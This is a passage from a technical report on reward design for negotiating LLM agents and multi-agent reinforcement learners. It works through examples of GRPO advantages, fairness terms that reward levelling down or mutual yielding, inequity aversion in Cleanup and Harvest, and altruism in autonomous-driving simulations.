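Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the utility term. Walking away earns zero utility reward, and so does a deal that violates the agent's own limit, because the term never goes negative. The constraints term does not distinguish the two either, since it compares offers with earlier offers and not with the agent's limit. A seller that steadily lowers its price and finally sells at a loss can earn the full reward for consistency.

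The algorithm they used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparison. It plays the same scenario several times, eight in this study, and gives each negotiation an advantage,

$$\hat A = \frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R + 0.0001},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the text of negotiations with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

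Suppose a seller will accept no less than \$100, a buyer will pay no more than \$150, and four sampled negotiations each score the full 1.5 on the first three reward terms combined (own arithmetic).

| What the seller does | Utility reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at \$130 | 0.6 | 2.1 | +1.63 |
| Sells at \$110 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Walks away | 0 | 1.5 | −0.82 |
| Sells at \$90 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.82 |

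Training discourages the walk-away exactly as much as the \$10 loss. Here at least both deserve some discouragement, since a good deal was available.

If the buyer's maximum is \$80 instead, the seller should walk away. Suppose it walks away twice and sells at \$80 twice. All four negotiations earn 1.5, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one in five messages in one of the walk-aways is unreadable, that negotiation's reward drops to 1.4. Its advantage becomes −1.73, and the other three negotiations, including both sales at a loss, get +0.58 each. A small formatting error can therefore reinforce selling at a loss, because dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.1 into large advantages (own arithmetic).

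The tie alone only makes the agent indifferent between accepting and walking away. It learns to favour accepting from the scenarios where a good deal exists, because there any deal within both sides' limits earns at least as much as walking away. The agent uses the same network in both kinds of scenario, so this habit of accepting can carry over from one to the other. The seller knows its own minimum and could treat the two kinds differently, but this reward gives it no incentive to do so.

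### How well the diagnosis fits the results

The 8B seller fits this explanation well, because imitation training had nearly eliminated its losing deals and they returned under a reward that did not penalise them. The 14B seller trained on the same reward but made almost no losing deals at any stage. Failing to penalise bad deals therefore allows an agent to learn them but does not guarantee that it will, and a model that already stays within its limit may continue to do so.

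The fall in surplus share is harder to explain. In scenarios with a good deal, the utility term equals, on average, the product in the table. Reinforcement learning raised that product from 29% to 40% for the 14B seller, so closing more deals on worse terms was an improvement as measured by the reward, and arguably by any sensible standard. The product fell in the other three rows. The 8B buyer even closed fewer deals after reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of what a bias towards closing would produce.

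In those three cases, the imitation-trained policy earned more from the utility term than the policy that replaced it. Gains on the other three terms might have made up the difference, which was 0.21 points for the 8B buyer on a scale that runs to 2.5. If they did not, the learning process was at fault, because it replaced a policy that already had the higher reward (own reasoning). The experiment, which Bergemann and colleagues call a pilot study, did not include a run with the tie removed.

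The paper also reports that violations of individual rationality fell from over 30% to under 5% between steps 20 and 40 of reinforcement learning. Some improvement is possible despite the tie, because a profitable deal earns more than a losing one wherever both are possible. But a starting rate above 30% is hard to reconcile with the test results, in which the imitation-trained models violated their limits in at most 1.25% of negotiations.

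### What carries over to rewards with a fairness term

The 8B seller sold at a loss even though its reward, unlike the one in the concession condition, included its own share of the surplus. The reward never counted that share as less than zero, so selling at a loss scored no worse than walking away. The same problem arises with any reward that scores a deal below the reservation value at least as high as a walk-away, whatever other terms the designer adds.

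A fairness term can turn the tie into a preference for the bad deal. Suppose the seller's minimum is \$100, the buyer's maximum is \$80 and they trade at \$90. Each loses \$10, so the payoff gap is zero and a gap-based fairness term gives its full score. If the term applies only to completed deals, the bad deal scores higher than walking away. If it also applies to failed talks, walking away gets the full score too, because both payoffs are zero, and the tie returns. A term based on the worst-off agent's payoff would favor walking away, at 0 against −10, unless negative payoffs are cut off at zero. A flat bonus for agreement is worse than the gap-based term because it rewards every bad deal, whether or not the losses are equal. These calculations are this report's own.

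### A buyer that passed through deadlock

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward without the tie. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a fixed copy of the same model. For a deal at price $P$, a buyer with budget $B$ facing a seller with cost $C$ received

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

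limited to the range from −1 to 1. Failed talks earned zero, so overpaying was worse than leaving. Proposing a price above the budget, or breaking the required format, ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. The absolute value matters when the seller's cost exceeds the budget. Without it, an overpaying buyer would divide one negative number by another and earn a positive reward.

In the four negotiations in the earlier table, the same rule would give the sale at \$90 a utility of −0.2. Its advantage would be −1.18, compared with −0.51 for walking away. When the buyer's maximum is \$80, the two walk-aways would each get an advantage of +1, and the two sales at a loss would each get −1 (own arithmetic).

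Liu and colleagues trained a buyer agent using GRPO with no imitation stage, and describe four phases of training. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. From iteration 12 to 20, it pushed too hard, negotiations ran long, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off as a few excellent deals offset many negotiations that earned zero. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers somewhat and the deal rate recovered. After that it lowered its opening offers again, but it had learned to bargain well enough over several turns to still reach a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

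A designer who looked only at the deal rate around iteration 15 would have thought the run was failing and might have added a bonus for agreement. But by the end of training, the deal rate on 128 held-out products had risen from 73% to 92%, and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals had risen from 24% to 84%. The rate of offers above budget had fallen from 10.35% to 0.10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, also closed 92% of deals against the same seller but captured only 44% of the surplus, a difference that the deal rate alone would not show.

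This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the tie, because Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, and only as a buyer, while sellers made most of the losing deals in the Bergemann experiment. Liu and colleagues blocked the seller from going below its cost, which protected it from losses but not from a very uneven split. An agent that keeps 84% of the surplus has learned to avoid deals that are bad for itself, but nothing in its reward favours sharing.

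Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of talks and took 41% of the surplus in those deals. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal in 91% of talks and took 18%. If failed talks count as zero, the trained buyer still averages a higher reward, about 0.31 compared with 0.17 (own calculation). Liu and colleagues report rewards of 0.41 and 0.18 for this test. These match the shares in completed deals, which is inconsistent with their rule that failed talks earn nothing.

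### Rewarding deliberation that ends in agreement

When agents argue about values, a program cannot compute a surplus because there is no price. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to discuss moral and practical dilemmas with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies received opposing aims, such as spending as little as possible and buying the best quality, and had up to seven turns to settle on a plan. The reward was zero if they failed to agree. If they agreed, the model wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. GRPO then updated the model on the text of the discussion but not on the write-up.

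Such a reward puts heavy pressure on agents to agree. The roughly 3% of training discussions that failed had an average advantage of −1.69. Anantaprayoon and colleagues included two safeguards against empty agreement. First, GPT-4o-mini had to confirm that both sides had consented to the same concrete plan. They instructed it to reject cases where one side gave in unwillingly, where the two "agreed to disagree" or put off the decision, and where they settled on vague principles with no specific actions. Second, they instructed the judge to favour solutions that advance everyone's ability to act over compromises in which each side loses a little, and to give the lower score when in doubt.

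The first safeguard rejects reluctant surrender, but an always-concede policy would pass if the agent gave up its aim cheerfully and endorsed a detailed plan. The second safeguard might catch some of these cases, since the judge sees both aims along with the final answer. However, the judge scores the answer on knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and does not separately measure how far each side's aim was met (own reasoning).

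Over training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and one of their comparisons supports this. A version of the model trained on the same values without negotiation also agreed faster than the original, in 1.67 rounds against 2.07, but a separate judge, GPT-5.2, preferred its resolutions to the original's in only 42% of comparisons. The negotiation-trained model was about as fast, at 1.64 rounds, but the judge preferred its resolutions to the original's in 63% of comparisons.

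Those preferences also come from a language model, and the judges in this study did not agree closely. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 discussions with the training judge's instructions, its scores correlated with the training judge's at only 0.24, although the two judges' average scores rose together. Whether a discussion ended in agreement was probably a more consistent signal than how good the agreement was, which would again make it easier for agents to learn to reach an agreement than to reach a good one.

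The reward also has no counterpart to a reservation value. Discussions reached agreement least often, 82.5% of the time, when one aim was a perfectly orderly plan and the other was a plan with an element of chaos. If honest agreement was impossible in some of the remaining 17.5%, the model still received zero for ending those discussions without agreement.

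## Equality reached by making everyone worse off

A fairness term can lead agents to reduce the group's total payoff, because the gap between two agents shrinks when the richer one loses as well as when the poorer one gains. Making payoffs more equal by lowering the higher ones without raising the lower ones is called levelling down. It differs from accepting every offer, which shifts payoff to the agent's partner but preserves the group's total.

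### When destroying payoff raises the reward

Suppose A and B train on the shared reward

$$R = x_A + x_B - \lambda\,|x_A - x_B|$$

and A is ahead. Destroying one unit of A's payoff lowers both the sum and the gap by one, so the reward changes by $\lambda - 1$. Levelling down therefore pays once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, for example, (9,1) scores −2 and (1,1) scores 2. In Kumar and Yeoh's weighted sum, with minus the gap as the fairness term, the same limit is $\beta = 0.5$. (All the calculations in this subsection are own arithmetic.)

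An even split of (5,5) scores 10, more than either. If A can give B a unit instead of destroying it, the sum stays the same and the gap falls by two, which raises the reward at any positive $\lambda$. Even a wasteful transfer is better than destruction, as long as some of the unit reaches B. Levelling down is therefore optimal only when the agents cannot transfer payoff, for instance because A is faster or better placed. Learners may still level down when transfers are possible, since A can lower its own payoff alone, while a transfer may need B to be in the right place to receive it.

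The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the two terms. If the efficiency term is the average payoff of $n$ agents, destroying a unit of the richest agent's payoff lowers it by only $1/n$, so with ten agents levelling down raises the reward once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. If the fairness term adds up the gaps between all pairs, destroying that unit narrows $n-1$ gaps, and the threshold with a summed efficiency term is $1/(n-1)$. A fairness term that measures only the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs is safer when several agents share the highest payoff. If nine agents have ten units each and the tenth has one, all nine must lose a unit to narrow the gap by one, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 9.

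### A ratio that favours equal poverty over unequal plenty

Jiang and Lu's fair-efficient reward, the ratio of average payoff to deviation from the average, has no $\lambda$, but it can be higher for an equal outcome with a low average than for an unequal one with a high average. They set $\epsilon$, a small constant in the denominator, to 0.1. If all agents get the same payoff and the average is 10% of the most an agent can get in one step, each receives a reward of $0.1/0.1 = 1.0$. If the average is 50% of the maximum, an agent whose payoff is 50% above or below the average receives $0.5/0.6$, or about 0.83. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the problem worse. At 0.01, an equal outcome at 1% of the maximum would score 1.0, against 0.98 for the unequal one (own arithmetic).

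Small steps do not always lead to the poor outcome, though. In the (9,1) example, with a maximum of ten, as A throws units away its reward falls from 0.56 to a low of 0.33 at about 2.6 units, then climbs to 1.0 at (1,1). An agent that adjusts gradually would therefore add to a large lead but give up a small one (own arithmetic).

The proof that optimal policies share everything equally has two steps. First, optimal policies leave none of the resource idle, because the agents could take up any idle part in proportion to what they already get, raising the average without changing anyone's relative distance from it. Second, they don't divide the whole resource unequally, because agents above the average could give some of their share to the others. The equal-allocation result requires the resources to be fully occupied, since other agents have to take what the richer ones give up. It also concerns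 the best joint policy, which agents that learn separately may never find.

Jiang and Lu expected a single policy to struggle with this reward, so they built FEN, a hierarchy in which each agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. The controller trains on the fair-efficient reward. One sub-policy trains only on the agent's own payoff, and the other three earn reward for varied behavior that the controller can distinguish.

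The table compares selfish agents, a single policy trained on the fair-efficient reward, and FEN in three games. The first is the grid with one resource and four agents. In the second, ten agents hunt ghosts, and an agent grows larger and faster with each ghost it eats, so early winners tend to keep winning. In the third, five agents collect gems from a limited supply. Each agent needs its own mix of gems to make a part, and a finished product takes one part from every agent.

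| Game | Agents | Group result | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resource | Selfish | 96% in use | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| | Single policy | 57% in use | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| | FEN | 90% in use | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Ghosts | Selfish | 791 eaten | 0.86 | 1 | 202 |
| | Single policy | 251 eaten | 0.06 | 23 | 26 |
| | FEN | 830 eaten | 0.06 | 79 | 94 |
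| Parts | Selfish | 19 products | 0.38 | 19 | 58 |
| | Single policy | 15 products | 0.18 | 15 | 24 |
| | FEN | 48 products | 0.10 | 48 | 63 |

In the ghost hunt, the single-policy agents were as equal as FEN's agents but ate less than a third as many ghosts. The learning process was at fault, because FEN's outcome scores about three times higher on the same reward that the single policy was trained on. But the reward does little to prevent such outcomes when learning fails. If the coefficient of variation stands in for a typical agent's distance from the average, the selfish agents receive about half the fair-efficient reward of the single-policy agents, although they ate three times as many ghosts (this report's calculation).

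The parts game is the clear case of levelling down. Compared with selfish agents, the worst-off agent under the single policy made 15 parts instead of 19, and the best-off made 24 instead of 58. The total also fell in the first two games, but that was not levelling down, because the worst-off agent did better than it would have among selfish agents.

FEN equalises partly by holding agents back. When an agent was above the average, its controller tended to switch away from the selfish sub-policy, and in the ghost hunt the other sub-policies had learned to avoid the ghosts. The group loses little from this because another agent can still eat the ghost. If unused opportunities disappeared, the same behaviour would reduce one agent's reward without benefiting any other (own reasoning).

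### Guilt, envy and three ways to close a gap

Fair negotiators in the Deal or No Deal experiments trained on a penalty for being behind and a penalty for being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended this reward to groups of $N$ agents that act over many steps. In its one-shot form it is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

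They describe aversion to being behind (coefficient $a$) as a simple model of envy and aversion to being ahead (coefficient $b$) as a simple model of guilt. This reward does not include the group's total.

With two agents, the coefficients determine which ways of closing a gap are worthwhile. This is the report's own calculation, and it covers only moves that do not reverse who is ahead.

| Move | Change in own payoff | Change in partner's payoff | Worthwhile when |
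|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ahead gives away a unit | −1 | +1 | $b > 1/2$ |
| Agent ahead destroys a unit of its own | −1 | 0 | $b > 1$ |
| Agent behind pays $k$ to cut its partner's payoff by $m$ | $-k$ | $-m$ | $a > k/(m-k)$, if $m > k$ |

At $b = 0.75$, the fair negotiators would therefore give payoff away but not destroy it. Refusing a lopsided offer is an example of the last move. An agent that turns down three units out of ten gives up three and makes its partner lose seven. This breaks even at $a = 0.75$, which is why those negotiators preferred no deal to any share below three units.

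*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) keeps the guilt coefficient $b$ below 1 in its two-agent version of this utility, which rules out burning. In larger groups, a narrower range of $b$ leads to giving without burning. In a group of five, an agent ahead of everyone else gains from giving a unit to one of the others only if $b$ exceeds 0.8, while the threshold for burning stays at 1 (own arithmetic).

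When agents act over many steps, the thresholds can fall a long way. Agents rarely receive payoffs at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_i^t = \delta\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is the payoff at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the share of the old total that remains. An apple eaten now adds to the agent's payoff once, but it adds to the agent's lead at every step until it fades. For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, the apple's full guilt penalty is $b/(1-\gamma\delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.97$, both chosen for illustration, leaving an apple uneaten pays once $b$ exceeds about 0.04 (own arithmetic). Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.05$.

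Researchers tested for these moves in small games where two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the player with all the apples can send the remaining ones to the other room. In another, the player with fewer apples can delete the other's uncollected apples but gains nothing by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed either button. Agents with a guilt term gave apples away, leaving fewer for themselves, and agents with an envy term levelled down by deleting the richer player's apples.

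### Cleanup and Harvest

The main experiments used two grid games with five agents, in which each apple eaten is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents leave it to remove waste from a river, which earns no points. In Harvest, an apple regrows faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have eaten all its apples. In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent. The agent that fires loses one point and the agent it hits loses 50, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points.

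In Cleanup, the guilt term helped but the envy term did not. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two agents came to do most of the cleaning, and the group collected far more than groups of selfish agents did. Hughes and colleagues argue that cleaning is the quickest way for an agent with this term to reduce its penalty, since cleaning creates apples for the others to eat. The agent could also close the gap by eating less, but raising the others' payoffs was easy to discover in this game. Most of the group needed the guilt term for this to work, because agents without it could exploit those that had it.

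Envy was more effective in Harvest, where a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining the agents that took too much. With $a = 5$, the incentive to fine is strong. In the two-agent, one-shot version without guilt, an agent that is one apple behind raises its reward by 4 by fining the other (own arithmetic). Guilt brought only a small improvement. An agent's lead in Harvest depends on where the apples are, so the guilt penalty is a noisy signal of when to hold back.

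Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation as grossly inefficient, with huge amounts of the group's payoff lost to fines. The loss is visible when one compares the points collected with the apples eaten. The group's total payoff was still higher than that of the selfish agents, so in this case some levelling down protected a resource that everyone would otherwise have ruined.

The same coefficients had less effect in Jiang and Lu's games, which had no beam. In the one-resource grid, use of the resource fell from 96% among selfish agents to 72%, while the worst-off agent's share rose only from 0 to 0.04. In the ghost hunt, the total fell from 791 to 702, while the coefficient of variation fell only from 0.86 to 0.80.

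### Equal and poor without a fairness term

Agents in Harvest can reach high equality without a fairness term. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, conference date 2022, online July 2026) compared four kinds of agent in a two-agent version of the game. Its equality score is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything. The last column is this report's own calculation, which splits the total according to that score.

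| Agents | Group payoff per step | Equality | Approximate payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| Trained on the group's average | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.32 and 0.26 |
| Selfish | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| Envy and guilt | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.23 and 0.20 |

The selfish agents were the most equal because they stripped the map together and then neither had anything left to collect. Ranking the methods by equality would put the selfish agents above the combined agents, even though the poorer combined agent earned about 40% more than the richer selfish one. The agents with envy and guilt were less equal than the selfish agents and also earned less. All four results come from one random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

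The combined agents trained on

$$u = \left(w R_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-w)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where each $R$ is an agent's discounted future payoff, $w$ is the weight on the agent's own, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger preference for equality. For positive payoffs, $u$ rises whenever either agent gains, so destroying payoff never raises it, however low $\rho$ is. It can fail in the other direction. The Harvest agents had $w = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.6$, and with those values the best division of ten units gives the agent itself about 1.1 and its partner 8.9. In the bargaining game, such an agent would concede almost everything (own arithmetic).

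In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, the combined agents again had the highest total (0.31 per step) and the highest equality (0.77), compared with 0.14 and 0.60 for the agents with envy and guilt. Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the reward separately. A preference for equality alone gave the agents little reason to preserve the resource they shared. In Cleanup, a stronger fairness preference spread payoffs and work more evenly but did not increase the amount of cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, moving $\rho$ from 1 to −1 did not significantly change the decline in the harvest, and $\rho = -10$ only lessened it. In the two-agent version, that decline disappeared once the agents put enough weight on each other's payoffs.

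### Agents that stopped eating

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents in Cleanup. When agents could see one another's true payoffs and the penalty for being ahead was strong, they stopped eating, and the group harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. The researchers suggest that true payoffs exaggerate an eater's lead over a cleaner because they do not yet include the apples the cleaner will soon be able to eat. They did not test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the calculation for fading totals, in which a small guilt coefficient makes an apple not worth eating.

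The tuning procedure therefore selected a weak penalty for being ahead. With it, five agents collected 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents, and the poorest agent's return rose from 5 to 96. A strong penalty in the same game left every agent with nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues then changed how an agent judges the others' payoffs. Each "self-referenced" agent learns to predict its own rewards and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. The most successful inequity-averse version also adds an estimate of what the agent could expect to earn from the other's position, so a cleaner near a recovering field no longer looks poor. These agents collected 1,353 apples, and the poorest received 252. But when each agent could see only a small window of the map, the estimate became misleading and the agents again collected nothing. In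 that setting, adding the same estimate to agents that saw true payoffs also cut their harvest from 573 apples to zero.

In Harvest, seven agents with true payoffs and the envy-and-guilt reward ended with an average group total of −1,935 per episode, while selfish agents earned 211. Only the beam subtracts points, so this average requires at least 38 hits per episode (own arithmetic). The 95% interval across the eight runs was ±4,576 points, so a few runs with heavy firing probably account for most of the loss. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy improved results in Harvest, but with fewer agents, a different learning algorithm and different coefficients. Whether fines deter overharvesting or leave everyone worse off seems to depend on such details.

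### When an apple is worth more to some agents

Equality becomes ambiguous when agents value the same thing differently. Suppose A and B share ten apples, and each apple gives A two points but B only one. Splitting the apples equally gives payoffs of 10 and 5. Equal payoffs require A to eat a third of the apples, which gives each agent about 6.7 points and lowers the total from 15 to 13.3. Moving one apple from A to B lowers the total by one point and narrows the gap by three, so it raises the sum-minus-gap reward when $\lambda$ exceeds one third. This is not levelling down, because B gains. If A can narrow the gap only by leaving its apples to rot, the threshold is 1, as before (own arithmetic).

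In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth two points to two of the five agents. A self-referenced agent cannot detect this difference because it values every apple as if it had eaten the apple itself. Even so, the poorest agent in inequity-averse groups earned 224 under the self-referenced reward, compared with 117 under true payoffs. No group divided the apples according to their value to each agent, even when the agents could see the true payoffs. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice as much.

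The experiments reused settings tuned for agents with identical values, and those settings did not include a strong penalty on being ahead. Such a penalty might make agents with true payoffs correct for the difference, or it might just as easily make those who value apples most stop eating them.

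## Mutual yielding and permanent self-sacrifice

Agents can also lose payoff without anyone destroying it, when each waits for the other. Suppose two cars, A and B, meet where the road has room for only one. If one goes and the other yields, they get 3 and 1. If both yield, they hesitate and get through late, and each gets 1.5. If both go, they crash and each gets −10. (Every calculation about this game is own arithmetic.)

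A selfish car does best by doing the opposite of the other car. Going earns 3 instead of 1.5 when the other car yields, and yielding earns 1 instead of −10 when the other car goes. The outcomes in which exactly one car goes are therefore equilibria, and they also have the highest total, 4, compared with 3 for mutual yielding.

### When both cars yield

Suppose both cars now train on the total payoff minus $\lambda$ times the gap. An encounter in which one car goes scores $4 - 2\lambda$, while mutual yielding scores 3 because it leaves no gap. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, the best policy is for both cars to yield at every encounter, which lowers the total payoff by a quarter. In Kumar and Yeoh's weighted sum, with the negative of the gap as the fairness term, this policy becomes best once $\beta$ exceeds one third.

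Destroying payoff does not raise this reward until $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Mutual yielding raises it at a lower $\lambda$ because one car loses 1.5 but the other gains 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.75$, neither car would destroy its own payoff just to close a gap, but the pair would yield to each other forever. A designer who checked only for levelling down would miss this.

If B always goes and the fairness weight $\lambda$ is above 12, A scores higher by crashing into B than by yielding. Yielding scores $4 - 2\lambda$, while a crash scores −20 regardless of $\lambda$ because it leaves no gap between the agents' returns to penalize.

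Cars can keep yielding to each other even when the reward is not faulty. If both cars run the same policy, choose independently, and cannot tell which has priority, the policy can only go with some probability $p$. On total payoff alone, with no fairness term, the best $p$ is 0.04, so both cars yield in 92% of encounters. Selfish cars in the same position settle at $p = 0.12$ and both yield 77% of the time. The reward correctly ranks an efficient encounter (4) above mutual yielding (3), but the cars lack a way to coordinate, such as a rule that the car on the right goes first.

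### Fairness per encounter or over time

The threshold of 0.5 holds when the fairness term applies to each encounter separately. The table shows what changes when the designer instead computes the gap once, from the payoffs accumulated over two encounters.

| Plan for two encounters | Total for each car | Score, gap per encounter | Score, gap on accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield twice | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
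| A goes both times | 6 and 2 | $8 - 4\lambda$ | $8 - 4\lambda$ |
| The cars take turns | 4 and 4 | $8 - 4\lambda$ | 8 |

If the fairness term compares accumulated payoffs, taking turns beats mutual yielding at every $\lambda$. With the gap computed per encounter, taking turns scores the same as always letting A go first, so the fairness term does not discourage permanent privilege. An odd number of encounters makes little difference. Over three encounters, the cars can take turns for two and both yield in the third, which gives each car 5.5, compared with 4.5 if both always yield.

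The timing of the penalty also matters. Many rewards penalize the running gap after every encounter rather than once at the end. Cars that take turns then have a gap of 2 after the first encounter, 0 after the second, and so on, so their penalty averages $\lambda$ per encounter. Taking turns beats mutual yielding only while $\lambda$ is below 1. If the running totals fade, with a share $\delta$ surviving from one encounter to the next as in the inequity-averse reward of Hughes and colleagues, taking turns is better in the long run only while $\lambda$ is below $(1+\delta)/2$.

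Jiang and Lu's ratio has a similar delay because it depends on each agent's average payoff so far. With $c = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, mutual yielding earns each car 5 per encounter from the start. Taking turns earns 1.11 after the first encounter and 6.67 after the second, and its accumulated reward does not overtake mutual yielding's until the fourteenth. A short training episode could therefore favour mutual yielding even though the fairness term covers the whole history.

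Cars can take turns only if the state records who went last. If it describes only the current encounter, no policy can depend on the past, whatever the reward. The same two cars rarely meet twice on a public road, so a useful running total would have to cover each car's encounters with all other cars.

### Social value orientation

Another kind of reward has no fairness term at all. It uses an angle $\phi$, called the agent's social value orientation, to set how much the other agent's payoff counts:

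$$R_i = \cos\phi\; x_i + \sin\phi\; x_j.$$

The angle comes from social psychology, where it describes how people weigh their own gains against those of others. At 0° an agent is selfish. At 45° it gives both payoffs the same weight, so it maximises the total. At 90° it counts only what the other agent gets.

Suppose B yields. If A also yields, its reward is $1.5\cos\phi + 1.5\sin\phi$. If A goes, its reward is $3\cos\phi + \sin\phi$. Yielding is at least as good when

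$$0.5\sin\phi \ge 1.5\cos\phi, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tan\phi \ge 3,$$

which holds from about 71.6° upwards. The 3 is the ratio of what A gains by going (1.5) to what B loses when A goes (0.5). If going cost the other car as much as it gained A, the threshold would be 45°.

At any angle between 0° and 90°, yielding is better than crashing if the other car goes. Above 71.6°, yielding is also better if the other car yields, so mutual yielding is the only equilibrium. At 90°, neither car goes, even though each car's reward would be highest if the other went.

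### Driving simulations from 2021 and 2022

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained cars at many angles between these extremes. They simulated a highway with four autonomous cars and 20 human-driven cars, which followed standard models of driver behaviour. One car tried to merge from a ramp. Vehicles could not stop, so a car that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp.

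An autonomous car's reward combined its own driving performance (distance, speed and smoothness) with that of the other vehicles, weighted by the angle. The altruistic part also included a bonus for a successful merge, which had roughly ten times the influence of anything else in the reward. A car at 0° received none of this bonus.

Toghi and colleagues then looked for the angle with the lowest average of the share of episodes with a crash and the share with a failed merge. The best angle was between the two extremes, which agrees with the right-of-way game. However, these rates don't explain why purely altruistic cars did worse. The cars may have yielded too much, or they may have driven badly because at 90° nothing rewarded a car for its own speed or smoothness. The angles in the two settings are also not comparable, because $\sin\phi$ multiplies one other car's payoff in the game but a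 sum over many vehicles on the highway (own reasoning).

At the best angle, when the autonomous cars gave equal weight to human-driven and autonomous vehicles, a human-driven car failed to merge in 12.2% of episodes. Most merges failed when the autonomous cars were selfish, or altruistic only towards one another. In successful merges, one autonomous car typically slowed down and opened a gap. This held up the traffic behind it, but both human-driven and autonomous cars still travelled further on average than when the autonomous cars were selfish.

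When only one car was altruistic and the rest were selfish, 74.4% of merges failed, and the average distance fell from 334 to 269 metres. The experimenters had chosen starting positions that required several cars to cooperate, which partly explains the result.

Two related papers provide less evidence about the extremes than they seem to. An earlier paper, *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), compared only 0° and 45°. It found fewer crashes and better traffic flow at 45°, but did not test pure altruism. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) states that neither extreme is best, but its experiments compare selfish cars with cars at an angle tuned by the 2021 method. The finding that neither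 extreme is best therefore rests on one set of simulations.

Valiente and colleagues added a highway exit to the merging task and varied the human drivers from conservative ones, which kept a three-second gap to the car ahead, to aggressive ones, which kept half a second. Altruism helped more as the drivers became more aggressive, but altruistic cars that had trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues suggest that conservative drivers made room for the merging car, so the autonomous cars learned to rely on them to do so. Cars trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture, coped with all types.

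### An agent that does all the work

Mutual yielding happens only when both cars are altruistic. When an altruistic car meets a selfish one, the altruistic car yields and gets 1, while the selfish car goes and gets 3. The total is 4, so every efficiency measure looks perfect, but after 100 such encounters the selfish car has 300 and the altruistic car has 100. The altruistic car is trained on the total reward, so it has no incentive to take a turn going first.

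A self-sacrificing car yields even to a partner that would wait, as cars with an angle above 71.6° do. Yielding to a partner that always goes doesn't show self-sacrifice, because a selfish car would do the same.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of one-sided sacrifice. It uses a four-agent version of Cleanup in which the river starts too polluted for any apples to grow and an agent has to walk to each piece of waste to remove it. Four selfish agents ended up with almost nothing.

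In one experiment, a single agent was trained on the group's total payoff alongside three selfish agents. After 30,000 episodes, it did all the cleaning and ate no apples, while the other three benefited from its work. This behavior was consistent with its reward, which had an efficiency term but no term for fairness or its own payoff. An apple counted the same whoever ate it, and the selfish agents would not have cleaned in its place.

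A fairness term would not necessarily have prevented this. If the three partners eat $a$ apples each and the cleaner eats none, the total minus $\lambda$ times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs is $(3 - \lambda)a$. This is negative when $\lambda > 3$, so the cleaner would score better by letting the river fill up, which leaves everyone with zero apples. Cleaning less and eating some of the apples might score better still, if there is time for both (own arithmetic).

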